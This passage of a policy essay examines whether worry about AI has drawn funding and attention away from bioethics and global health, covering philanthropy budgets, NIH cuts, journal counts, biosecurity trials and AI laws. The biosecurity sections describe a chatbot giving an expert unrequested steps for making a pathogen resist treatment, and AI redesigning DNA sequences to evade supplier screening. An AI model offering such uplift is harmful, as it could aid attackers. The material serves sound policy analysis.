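No published study appears to have measured whether warnings about AI reduce concern about health care, poverty or climate change. The Covid-19 research measured spillover from a pandemic, while Grunewald and the headline experiments compared some AI risks with others. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other societal issues, but their article does not report the results. Their data are public, so another researcher could analyze the responses.

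A better experiment would make people choose between causes. Researchers could show half the participants headlines warning that AI could cause human extinction, then give everyone $10 to divide between a malaria charity, a local hospital, an AI safety group and themselves. Suppose those who saw no headlines gave $3 to malaria and $1 to AI safety, while those who saw them gave $2.50 and $2, and both groups gave the hospital the same amount. Half of the extra dollar for AI safety would have come from malaria, and the other half from money people would otherwise have kept. Repeating the headlines for several months and then asking for another donation would show whether the effect grew or wore off.

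## Whether AI has taken money, staff and journal space from bioethics and global health

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, makes the choice in that imagined experiment every year, with much larger sums. It is the largest donor linked to effective altruism, and it funds both AI safety and malaria nets. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

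### A donor that pays for both

Coefficient Giving's AI grants have grown quickly. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 to AI safety, AI security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training people for such work. The figure rose to $351 million in 2025, and the organisation expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that researches how to make AI systems behave as people intend.

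Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a smaller AI figure for 2025, $157 million, because it counts only technical safety research. It also says that the organisation's total giving rose by over 50% that year, to over $1 billion. If the total was $1 billion and the rise was 50%, the budget looked roughly like this:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million |
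| Everything else | about $500 million | about $650 million |
| Total | about $670 million | about $1 billion |
| AI's share | 25% | 35% |

AI's share rose by ten percentage points, and funding for everything else still grew by about $150 million. But that includes housing policy and protection against engineered pandemics, so funding for global health could have fallen. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts 2025 grants for people's health and wellbeing at more than $400 million, but that figure includes grants for farm animals.

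Coefficient's standard for funding health programmes is better evidence of whether AI has taken money from them. In early 2026 Coefficient required a programme to save a year of healthy life for about $50. In July it relaxed this to $100, the level of 2022 and 2023. A charity that could save healthy years for $80 each would have qualified in 2022, failed in early 2026 and qualified again that August. While the stricter standard applied, Coefficient was turning down health programmes that it would once have accepted and spending hundreds of millions of dollars on AI. That is a real opportunity cost, but AI may not have been the reason for the stricter standard. A donor may also raise its standard because it expects to have less money overall.

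Global health funding then rose sharply too. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced in July that programmes recommended by GiveWell would get $1 billion that year instead of the planned $175 million. This is nearly as much as Coefficient had committed to them over the previous decade. The money pays for work such as adding iron to flour in India, at about 17 cents per person a year. Together with Coefficient's funding for AI and biosecurity, the $1 billion already exceeds the $2 billion in total giving forecast for the whole of 2026 in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

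AI is partly responsible for the increase. Coefficient Giving expects donors to have much more money for global health in the coming years, and wants charities to grow in time to use it. It says much of this money depends on the value of "some extremely volatile assets", which it doesn't name. In its chief executive's letter, however, it expects the AI boom to produce a wave of new philanthropy, and Semafor calls Coefficient a favourite of executives at the AI company Anthropic. A secondary reason for the increase is that AI might make the whole world much richer. Poor countries would then need less charity later, so a fixed sum for health would do more good if donors spent it now.

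People who take powerful AI seriously may therefore spend more on malaria in the short run. But if the sum is fixed, money spent in 2026 will not be available in 2030. Coefficient calls the $1 billion a one-off and admits that the donations it hopes for may never arrive. If AI companies lost most of their value, malaria programmes could suffer badly. The collapse of the boom would cause that harm whether or not anyone had worried about extinction.

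The $1 billion for AI still has an opportunity cost. At $100 per year of healthy life, it would buy 10 million years if enough programmes could deliver them at that price. That is doubtful, because GiveWell already has to find uses for another $1 billion. The chief executive acknowledges in the letter that Coefficient faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", although nearly every fund has a larger budget in 2026.

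Thorstad claimed that effective altruists had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and possibly billions, from saving lives to AI safety. Spending on AI is now close to his higher figure, but "moved" fits less well, since Coefficient's largest global health commitment grew nearly sixfold in the same year. Some effective altruists make the opposite complaint. *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, a forum post, calls the GiveWell decision a bad one because money for AI, biosecurity or American democracy would probably achieve much more over ten years.

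According to Click2Houston's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free* (2025), outside donors also gave more than $300 million over about two years on Coefficient's advice, mostly to global health. Some of Coefficient's grants serve both AI and global health, and could reasonably be counted under either. For example, Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient programme worth $10–30 million for research and policy work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries.

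### Cuts to aid

Government decisions in 2025 did far more damage to global health than any change in Coefficient's budget could have. The United States had been spending more than $10 billion a year on health in other countries. In 2025 it dismantled its aid agency, USAID, and cancelled most of the agency's programmes.

GiveWell (2026) responded with grants of its own, mostly for malaria. Some bought supplies, and others guaranteed the budgets of programmes whose expected payments were uncertain. It looked for the gaps that would be most useful to fill and did not try to replace the lost money in general. In a post about Coefficient's original $175 million, GiveWell said that needs were greater than a year before and would probably keep growing as the effects of the cuts mounted.

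The administration said the cuts would end waste and make aid serve American interests. Officials with those aims would have had the same reasons to close USAID if nobody had heard of superintelligence. Malaria budgets fell between 2024 and 2026 while AI safety budgets multiplied, so someone comparing them could easily conclude, mistakenly, that one change caused the other.

### Research grants and the money for bioethics

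In the United States, much of the public money for bioethics comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. Its genome institute pays for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics, and since 1993 the law has reserved at least 5% of the human genome budget for this research. Funding for this part of bioethics therefore depends on the genome budget, whatever happens in AI.

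NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) reports $35.3 billion in research grants, slightly more than in previous years. But NIH made fewer awards, partly because it began to pay for more projects in full at the start, as the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* explains. A project that costs $500,000 a year for five years used to take $500,000 from the first year's budget. It now takes $2.5 million if NIH pays for it in full at the start, which could have started five such projects under the old system. Colleges4us (2025), citing The New York Times, says NIH made 3,500 fewer competitive grants in 2025 and lists the genome institute among those with the largest declines.

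NIH also cancelled grants it had already made. The Hastings Center's *Your Study is Terminated* counts more than 2,600 cancellations by mid-2025, worth nearly $9 billion, and says that funding cuts affected over 74,000 people enrolled in research. It asks what doctors owe a volunteer who has an experimental device in her brain when the study suddenly stops. *Ginexi Written Testimony* (2026) reports that NIH had terminated or suspended at least 5,468 grants by April 2026, disproportionately in infectious disease, vaccines and health disparities. Ginexi fiercely opposes the administration's grant policy, and many of the suspended projects may have resumed, but by this count more than $450 million was still missing after orders to restore grants.

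Work on infectious disease and health inequality, which is close to what Farmer wanted more of, lost money because of political decisions about those subjects and about NIH. Nothing in these accounts suggests that officials moved the money to AI research.

AI is prominent in the bioethics research that NIH now invites. *Strengthening Biomedical Research, Promoting Trust, and Improving Health through Bioethics Research* (NIH, 2026) lists five areas of interest and puts AI first, before informed consent. Gene editing, organ shortages and end-of-life care appear further down, among the interests of the heart and lung institute. But the notice only invites researchers to apply through NIH's general grant schemes, and individual institutes may or may not reserve money for the topic. An earlier NIH notice, *NOT-OD-25-015*, offered extra payments specifically for research on bioethical issues. A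 bioethicist might reasonably respond to the 2026 list by including AI in her next proposal, but the list's order doesn't show which topics get funded.

There seems to be no published total for what governments and foundations spend on bioethics, so it is hard to say whether the field is gaining or losing money, or why. Greenwall Foundation's *The Future of Bioethics* describes a grant of $284,647 to Sandra Soo-Jin Lee at Columbia University, who will spend two years mapping which parts of bioethics have lost federal money or priority. Coefficient's grant to Resolution was about 560 times as large, but Coefficient doesn't describe bioethics as one of its main causes, so the field probably wouldn't have received that money anyway.

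### A commission that closed before the boom

Bioethics has also lost its most visible place in American government. From the 1970s through Barack Obama's presidency, presidents of both parties relied on national bioethics advisory bodies. Bortolotto and Stevens point out in *Medical AI* that neither Joe Biden nor Donald Trump, in either of his terms, has worked with one.

Obama's bioethics commission ended in January 2017, almost six years before ChatGPT, so the recent alarm about AI can't explain why it disappeared. That alarm might help explain why Biden didn't create a new one in the second half of his term, when his staff were busy with an executive order on AI. But Biden had gone nearly two years without a commission before ChatGPT appeared.

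Bortolotto and Stevens see medical AI as a reason to bring bioethicists back into policy, and would ideally like another federal commission to consider it. If concern about AI led to a new commission, it could also discuss organ donation or embryos.

### Edited and ranked embryos

Such a commission would have had plenty to discuss in 2025. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had caused an international scandal by announcing the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. By 2025, American companies were raising money to develop the technique. Preventive, whose backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, announced about $30 million for research into whether embryo editing could be safe. Other companies, including Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, were selling tests that rank IVF embryos by their predicted disease risk and predicted traits such as intelligence.

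Attention to AI had not ended opposition to heritable genome editing. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on it. In December 2025, the medical news site STAT, whose bioethics series was partly funded by the Greenwall Foundation, published an article on the subject headlined "As Dangerous Eugenic Ideas Spread, NIH Falls Silent". Another article in the series reported that scientists and bioethicists wanted global oversight of brain organoids, clusters of human brain cells grown in a laboratory.

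Comparing the response to a company's embryo-editing plans with the reaction to He Jiankui would not be a very fair test of whether AI weakened that response, because plans naturally cause less alarm than the birth of two gene-edited children.

Anyone who blames AI would also need to rule out older explanations. Since 1996 Congress has banned federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, and since 2015 it has prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. These rules give the two agencies best placed to hold a public debate little reason to do so. Altman's investment also makes it harder to treat AI and embryo editing as rivals for attention, since a reporter investigating what technology executives want for humanity has good reason to write about both.

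### Counting papers and people

No published study appears to have measured what share of bioethics papers or conference talks is now about AI, or whether the number of papers and talks on other subjects has fallen or only their share. The claim that AI has pushed other subjects out of the journals is therefore untested.

Papers on the ethics of AI in health care have multiplied. *Ethics of AI in healthcare* examined 227, the earliest from 2007, and 203 of them appeared between 2020 and 2024. But 96 of the 227 were editorials, which usually take up only a page or two. Because the search covered only papers on AI, it can't show whether papers on other subjects, such as dying, became less common.

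Finding out whether AI has taken journal space from other topics requires counting everything the journals publish. *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science* came close, with a collection of 19,488 texts from seven leading bioethics journals. It identified 91 meaningful topics using a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur in the same papers, such as "embryo" and "implantation", and treats each group as a topic. The collection ends in early 2021, but a researcher could apply the same method to later issues and see which topics shrank as AI grew.

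Anyone checking whether AI has displaced other topics in bioethics journals would have to allow for other causes of change. In *Journal of Medical Ethics at 50*, Dranseika, Bystranowski and Żuradzki analysed everything that journal had published since 1975. They give race, privacy and vaccination as examples of topics that have recently grown across bioethics. AI may have grown too, with some of the papers on it classed under privacy. They attribute abrupt changes to outside events such as epidemics, to trends in the field and to editors' preferences. If papers on Covid-19 vaccines replaced papers on end-of-life care in 2021, someone comparing 2019 with 2025 could wrongly attribute the loss to AI.

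Two 2025 surveys of bioethics research don't list AI among the main themes. Rahimi, Soheili and Moradi (2025), in *Research hotspots and development trends of medical ethics and bioethics*, divide the field into nine clusters, including clinical ethics and the principles of bioethics in Islam. *Bibliometric Analysis of Bioethics and Medical Ethics Publications Originating from Türkiye* (2025) covers 181 papers and names themes such as informed consent and the end of life. A subject that began growing quickly only in the last few years could easily be too small to stand out in either survey. The Turkish study also found that output grew by 9.33% a year, which doubles it in about eight years. In a field growing that fast, AI could increase its share considerably while every other subject also gained papers.

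Much work on AI ethics doesn't take up space in bioethics journals. *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that most of it appears in well-known journals and conferences, such as the *Journal of Business Ethics* and a conference on AI, ethics and society.

A bioethicist who writes for a computing conference takes no space from bioethics journals, but she has less time for other work. Nobody seems to have counted how many bioethicists have moved to AI. Frank and Klincewicz, in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, give reasons to expect that some have. Funding agencies emphasise AI in their calls for proposals, universities advertise jobs and doctoral places in AI ethics, and a philosopher who works on it may get to advise companies or speak at prestigious events. Researchers can also keep their old subject and describe it as AI, which would make counts of papers misleading. If a scholar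 of unfair access to kidney transplants adds "algorithmic" to her title, her paper could be counted under AI instead of transplantation, even though she is studying the same patients.

These incentives have more to do with AI ethics in general than with extinction. The people who work on extinction seem to come mostly from other fields. MATS, a training programme that Coefficient Giving has supported since 2019, began as a summer course to prepare software engineers for AI safety. Coefficient, citing the programme's own account, says that over 80% of former participants now work full-time in AI safety and security. Most of them would probably be writing other software otherwise. Coefficient's own staff may face a more direct choice between AI and other causes, because the organisation says a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its AI and biosecurity work. Its chief executive spent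 most of his career there on global health and wellbeing and was at first sceptical about the AI programme he now oversees.

### Electricity ethics

Frank and Klincewicz also doubt that many of these subjects belong to AI ethics. A ventilator runs on electricity, but nobody would ask an expert in "electricity ethics" when doctors may switch it off, because the question is about dying, consent and who gets to decide. Similarly, when a court uses software to predict which prisoners will reoffend, the real problem may be the practice of predicting crime. They point out that the same objection would apply if the predictions came from a toy fortune-telling ball.

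They think such confusion wastes effort, because time spent on AI ethics "as such" could have gone to work in political philosophy, law or engineering ethics that would deal with the actual problem. They add that AI has drawn public attention away from poverty, inequality, climate change and international conflicts. Their example is the 2023 pause letter, which asked whether we should automate away all jobs but, in their view, ignored the part that globalisation and badly regulated capitalism play in job losses. The letter may well have described the problem too narrowly, but this doesn't show that anyone cancelled a programme about globalisation to discuss the letter.

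Their own chapter contains much of the case against the comparison with electricity. They cite Iason Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi, who argue that AI differs from other complex technologies because people often can't see how it reaches a decision, it has more freedom to decide, and it behaves more like an agent. Electricity has none of these features. If a diagnostic system recommends stopping treatment and can't explain why, the patient's family faces a problem that an ordinary ventilator doesn't create. Philosophers also argue about "responsibility gaps", such as when a self-driving car kills someone and it isn't clear whom to blame. But similar gaps existed before AI. When programmers reused old code in the Ariane rocket and it failed, so many people had contributed that it was hard to hold any of them responsible.

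An insurer that refuses to pay for necessary care does the same wrong whether it uses software or a clerk, and an expert on insurance may understand that wrong better than an expert on AI. But explaining an AI system's opaque diagnosis to a patient requires someone who knows how the system works. Frank and Klincewicz would reserve AI ethics mostly for people with doctorates in moral philosophy and a good knowledge of computing, though they admit this could exclude the people whom AI harms. Their proposal might reduce confusion, but it wouldn't obviously free many philosophers to work on poverty.

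### What medical AI ethics leaves out

As recently as 2021, Murphy, Di Ruggiero and colleagues complained in *Artificial intelligence for good health* of "limited attention by the academic bioethics community" to AI in health. They screened 12,722 records and found only 103 that discussed AI, health and ethics in any depth. Of these, 48 dealt with care robots, 36 with diagnosis and 16 with precision medicine, which tailors treatment to the individual patient. The literature contained little on public health or poorer countries, and 59 of the 103 had lead authors in the United States or Britain.

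This repeats Farmer's complaint about bioethics, now within medical AI ethics. But the searches ended in 2018, and the finding is now partly out of date. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health* (Couture, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 243 articles on population health and described an "explosion of publications".

Some specific gaps remain. *Ethical and social considerations of applying artificial intelligence in healthcare* lists gaps that earlier reviews had noticed, including the lack of a framework for holding anyone accountable when public health agencies use AI, and too little work on gender bias in radiology and on consent in mental health care. *AI-Y* applies an ethical checklist to six cases, from dementia care in Sweden to tests for cervical cancer and tuberculosis in poorer countries. It finds widespread ethical gaps in the tools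 themselves, especially about whether they work for people unlike those in their training data.

Fiske and colleagues think the largest omission is AI's effect on health through the environment. In Querétaro, Mexico, where droughts are becoming more common, data centres use an estimated 15 billion litres of water a year, about 13% of the metropolitan area's total use. In the United States, pollution linked to data centres could cause 1,300 additional premature deaths a year by 2030. A hospital might therefore adopt software that improves malaria care but runs in data centres that add very slightly to the warming that helps malaria spread.

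The American estimate is small beside the 7 million premature deaths a year that the World Health Organization attributes to air pollution, so it doesn't show that the environment should come before every other concern about AI. It does suggest journals could reasonably do what Fiske and colleagues propose and require researchers to report the carbon footprint of their AI systems. Fiske and colleagues also want funders to compare the cost of AI tools with what the same money could do for clinics that lack medicines and can't pay their staff properly. That comparison is about buying AI, and bioethicists would have to give AI more attention, at least for a while, to carry it out.

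## Governing AI and biomedicine in parallel, 2025–2026

Many people who reject the distraction argument say that governments and bioethicists can deal with AI and medicine at the same time. This is easy to believe, since states already run both schools and navies, but the claim can mean several things. A government may set up separate bodies with separate budgets, a bioethics organisation may take on AI as another subject, or people from both fields may work on a shared problem, such as the use of AI to make a biological weapon.

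Separate budgets protect the funding for AI and for biomedicine, but ministers still have to divide their time between the two. When a bioethics centre takes on AI with its existing staff, the two subjects also compete for the staff's time. Problems that the fields share are the most promising case, because the same work can serve both. The reconciliation papers of 2017 to 2021 looked for similar overlaps, but only between different concerns about AI.

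### Separate bodies in Britain

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. According to the government's text, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will use advanced AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Reid (2026) sees the lab as part of a pattern in which ministers create institutions outside existing departments to handle different aspects of AI. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, got another £120 million, and a new institute on the economics of AI got £23 million.

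Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists £100 million for the lab and £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. The full package, which also includes £130 million for cyber defence and £120 million for a fund that supports British AI, comes to £558 million. About 30% of it goes to protection against disease. This looks like parallel work, in which setbacks at the AI Security Institute needn't hold back vaccines. But all the money comes from the Treasury, and it is unclear from the announcement how the Treasury would otherwise have spent it. The new institutions would look just as separate if their funding had been taken from hospital budgets.

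OpenAI and Anthropic promised the lab up to £200 million more, mostly in computing power and credits for using their models. Hospitals can't use model credits to pay nurses, so this contribution hardly competes with health spending. But it does raise Jecker and colleagues' 2024 worry about conflicts of interest, because another British institute tests these companies' models. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's adviser on AI.

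### Bioethics organisations take on AI

The World Health Organization published guidance on the ethics of AI for health in 2021, and in 2024 it added more than 40 recommendations on large general-purpose models. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on bioethics in 2005 and a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Its work on AI did not keep it from returning to a subject close to medicine in 2025, when it adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology.

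The Hastings Center, an American research institute, collected 21 essays from its online forum in *Artificial Intelligence*. Their topics include chatbots that imitate the dead, software that predicts suicide, a Pennsylvania lawsuit over a chatbot that allegedly practised medicine, and what regulators should do about humanlike machine intelligence. None of the essay summaries mentions biological weapons, although people trained in the ethics of medical research might have more to offer on that AI danger than on any other.

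The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethics and Artificial Intelligence* covers medical diagnosis, lost jobs and students who have ChatGPT write their essays. Its author, Joseph Meaney, also considers human extinction. He holds that only God creates life, so nobody can build a self-aware artificial life form that turns on humanity. But he thinks people could set "highly dangerous computer intelligences" in motion, and recalls that during the Cold War people refused to launch nuclear missiles that an automated system would have launched. His theological argument offers limited reassurance, because a system can pursue a harmful goal without being self-aware.

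These organisations show that bioethicists can write about AI without abandoning their field, though it leaves less time for their other subjects. In *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents*, an editorial in the American Journal of Bioethics, Stroud and Sharp (2026) suggest that software agents might save bioethicists some time by summarising a patient's records for an ethics consultation, drafting the notes of a family meeting or carrying out research interviews. They don't know whether such a tool would notice a subtle disagreement between relatives about when to stop treatment. They want bioethicists to help evaluate the tools, which would also take time.

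### How much does AI help a beginner make a virus?

Biological misuse concerns both AI and biomedicine because neither field can assess it alone. An AI researcher can find out what information a model can provide about viruses, but only a biologist can judge whether that information would be of practical use in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used isn't known to cause disease. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and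 76 to a group with only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Participants got no teaching apart from safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included useless ones.

Hong and colleagues mainly measured how many people completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% of their users succeeded and 55.3% of the others did, although chance could explain that gap (p = 0.059). After pooling the tasks, the team estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean the models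 made success less likely, to 2.62.

The result surprised many specialists. A member of the team, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. They were right not to lower them much, because so few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, acknowledges in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result.

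The models look far more useful on written problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners without them, and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. In a test of laboratory troubleshooting reported in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading virologists averaged 22%, beginners with language models 28%, and the latest models on their own 55% to 61%, so the beginners evidently failed to use much of the help they had.

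People disagree about why the help made so little difference in the lab. Many biologists stress tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily write down, such as how to recognise a dish of unhealthy cells. Participants in both groups did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. But an analysis of participants' conversations with the models by SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave wrong advice. The reason matters for predicting the next trial, because newer models may give better advice, but even a chatbot that describes a healthy cell perfectly can't look at the cells under the microscope for the user.

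### Small gains over many steps

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera argues that a beginner would have almost no chance of building a bioweapon, even with real help from AI on some steps. If a project has seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole project succeeds less than 1% of the time. Olvera thinks AI helps substantially only with finding materials, while growing, stabilising, testing and releasing an organism remain physical work.

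The argument depends on how many steps AI improves. The table applies the trial's estimate of 1.42 to Olvera's example, so that each step AI helps with succeeds 71% of the time instead of 50%:

| Steps that AI makes easier | Chance that all seven succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| One | 1.1% |
| Three | 2.2% |
| All seven | 9.1% |

Olvera is right that help on one step changes little, but the same modest help on every step would make a beginner nearly twelve times as likely to succeed. If the true figure were 0.74, at the bottom of the range, relying on AI throughout would instead cut the chance of success to about 0.1%. The trial is therefore compatible with AI being a serious danger, a minor one or a hindrance to a would-be terrorist. It also didn't test several of the steps, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and nobody had to release anything.

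A biological attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who runs a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, says "most people don't want to do terrorism". The few who do have rarely been skilled biologists, and the fear is that AI will supply the skill they lack.

### What the developers found in 2026

The participants used mid-2025 models, and companies have since released much more capable ones. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with a 2026 model, so the public depends largely on developers' own assessments of those models. In June 2026 Anthropic judged in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, its safety report on two new models, that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic also concluded that the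 model had not reached the company's threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic's warning sounds much more alarming than the trial but doesn't contradict it. Hong and colleagues studied beginners working alone, while the warning concerns groups with money and expertise, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask again. A good assistant may help such groups more than it helps beginners. Hong and colleagues also say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst the most advanced models could do.

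However, the developers' findings are harder to check than the trial's, because outsiders can't easily repeat a company's internal tests. The company also has a conflict of interest. In the trial, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before they began and hid from the assessors which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, did help fund the trial, though the paper states that funders had no authority over the design.

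Independent experts have raised similar alarms from experience. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which relays reporting by the New York Times, describes a test by David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist. A chatbot explained how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and added further steps he had not requested. The chatbot's company added safeguards, which Relman considered insufficient. His account shows what a chatbot will give an expert who can already judge the answer, but not how far a beginner would get with the same text.

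### Joining the two kinds of oversight

Someone who tried to make a pathogen with AI's help would first face the model's safeguards. A developer can train the model to refuse, filter its answers and ban users who keep asking. If the person got past those, they would probably need synthetic DNA, and the supplier could check the order and the customer. A university's biosafety staff might notice the work, and if everything else failed, disease surveillance and vaccines would limit the damage. AI regulators can act on the model's safeguards, but the other barriers are the responsibility of people who oversee biology.

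Suppose a model's safeguards stop half of all attempts and DNA screening stops four-fifths of the rest. One attempt in ten gets through, compared with one in five with screening alone. This assumes that the two barriers fail independently, but AI may link their failures. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that most suppliers compare orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins. AI can redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function but no longer resembles anything in the database. If a model's safeguards fail, the model could then help its user evade the supplier's screening too, so the people who test AI models and the people who design screening need to talk to each other.

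Gammack, who runs a synthetic DNA company, wants the government to regulate it. Responsible suppliers pay for screening and sometimes turn away customers, who can then go to a supplier that doesn't check. A law would impose the cost on every supplier, which would benefit both biosecurity and Gammack's company. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks of such legislation.

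The American government issued a policy on DNA screening on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. The policy also covers benchtop machines that print DNA in the laboratory. Researchers who break the rules can lose funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, and a later administration can revise it.

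Worry about AI may have helped bring about this policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science, introduces the policy as a response to growing fear that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to produce. If so, concern about AI strengthened a protection that biologists had wanted for years. But the policy carries out a 2025 executive order on biological research safety that mostly addressed risky experiments with pathogens. Hopkins attributes the momentum behind screening to bipartisan agreement on national security, industry support and earlier biosecurity incidents. Concern about AI probably added some pressure to a campaign already under way.

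### A test in Europe

Events in the European Union in the summer of 2026 seemed to show that legislators could not regulate the most powerful AI models without neglecting present harms. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. A law that came into force a week earlier had postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

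Gebru or Kaltheuner could reasonably say they had warned about this. The makers of frontier models face a regulator now, while a job applicant rejected by biased software must wait 16 months longer for protection than the Act originally specified. Patients may wait even longer, because the 2028 date applies to AI inside products covered by their own safety laws, a group that included many medical devices in the 2024 Act.

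The timetable alone can't show that Europe gave up the hiring rules for the rules on models. In 2024, legislators had already set the date when the powers over models would begin. When the Commission proposed the delay, it argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, and it also wanted to reduce the burden on European business. Neither reason concerns extinction. Better evidence of a trade-off would be a negotiator conceding the hiring rules to save the rules on models, or a Commission unit moving its lawyers from one to the other.

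The same amending law also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. Such images already harm people. The law therefore delayed some protections against present harm and added others, while the EU's powers over frontier models took effect on schedule.

Work on health legislation also continued. In December 2025, a month after the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, European negotiators reached a provisional deal on a major reform of medicines rules that had been in progress since 2023. Nothing suggests that the AI Act held up the reform, though negotiators might have finished sooner if AI had not also needed attention.

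### A test in California

California's approach looks more like parallel work on AI and biomedicine. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on independent AI audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors must register with the state from 2029 and may apply for official accreditation, though no company has to hire one. Nine days later Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier AI companies and of having a government-verified "kill switch".

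On 30 September the Governor of California signed a set of laws on AI at work. According to the Governor's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), employers may not rely on AI alone to discipline or dismiss anyone, and must disclose when an AI system has caused a mass layoff. The same package included a law to protect the public from engineered viruses, which requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and what they ship.

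California also legislated on AI in medicine. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) describes one new law, which takes effect in January 2027. Clinics must let doctors use their own judgement when AI informs a decision, and may not have AI do work on its own that requires a medical licence. Companies that offer health chatbots to consumers must follow the state's medical confidentiality rules. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) lists five main bills on AI in health care that reached the governor. He signed three and vetoed two, but praised the aims of both vetoed bills and asked legislators to try again.

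The audit laws don't clearly belong to either side of the old dispute. An auditor checks whether a company complies with state law, which could mean California's 2025 law on catastrophic risks from frontier models or a law against biased hiring. Stix and Maas had hoped for agreements like this, but someone must still decide which systems the auditors examine first.

Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that legislators passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy on 31 August, the last day of the session. If bills ever crowd each other out, it should happen on a day like that. But CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto* (2026) reports that he signed hundreds of bills that year, on subjects including voting, immigration and insurance. The legislature can clearly handle more than one subject, though this total doesn't show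 which bills died waiting for a hearing.

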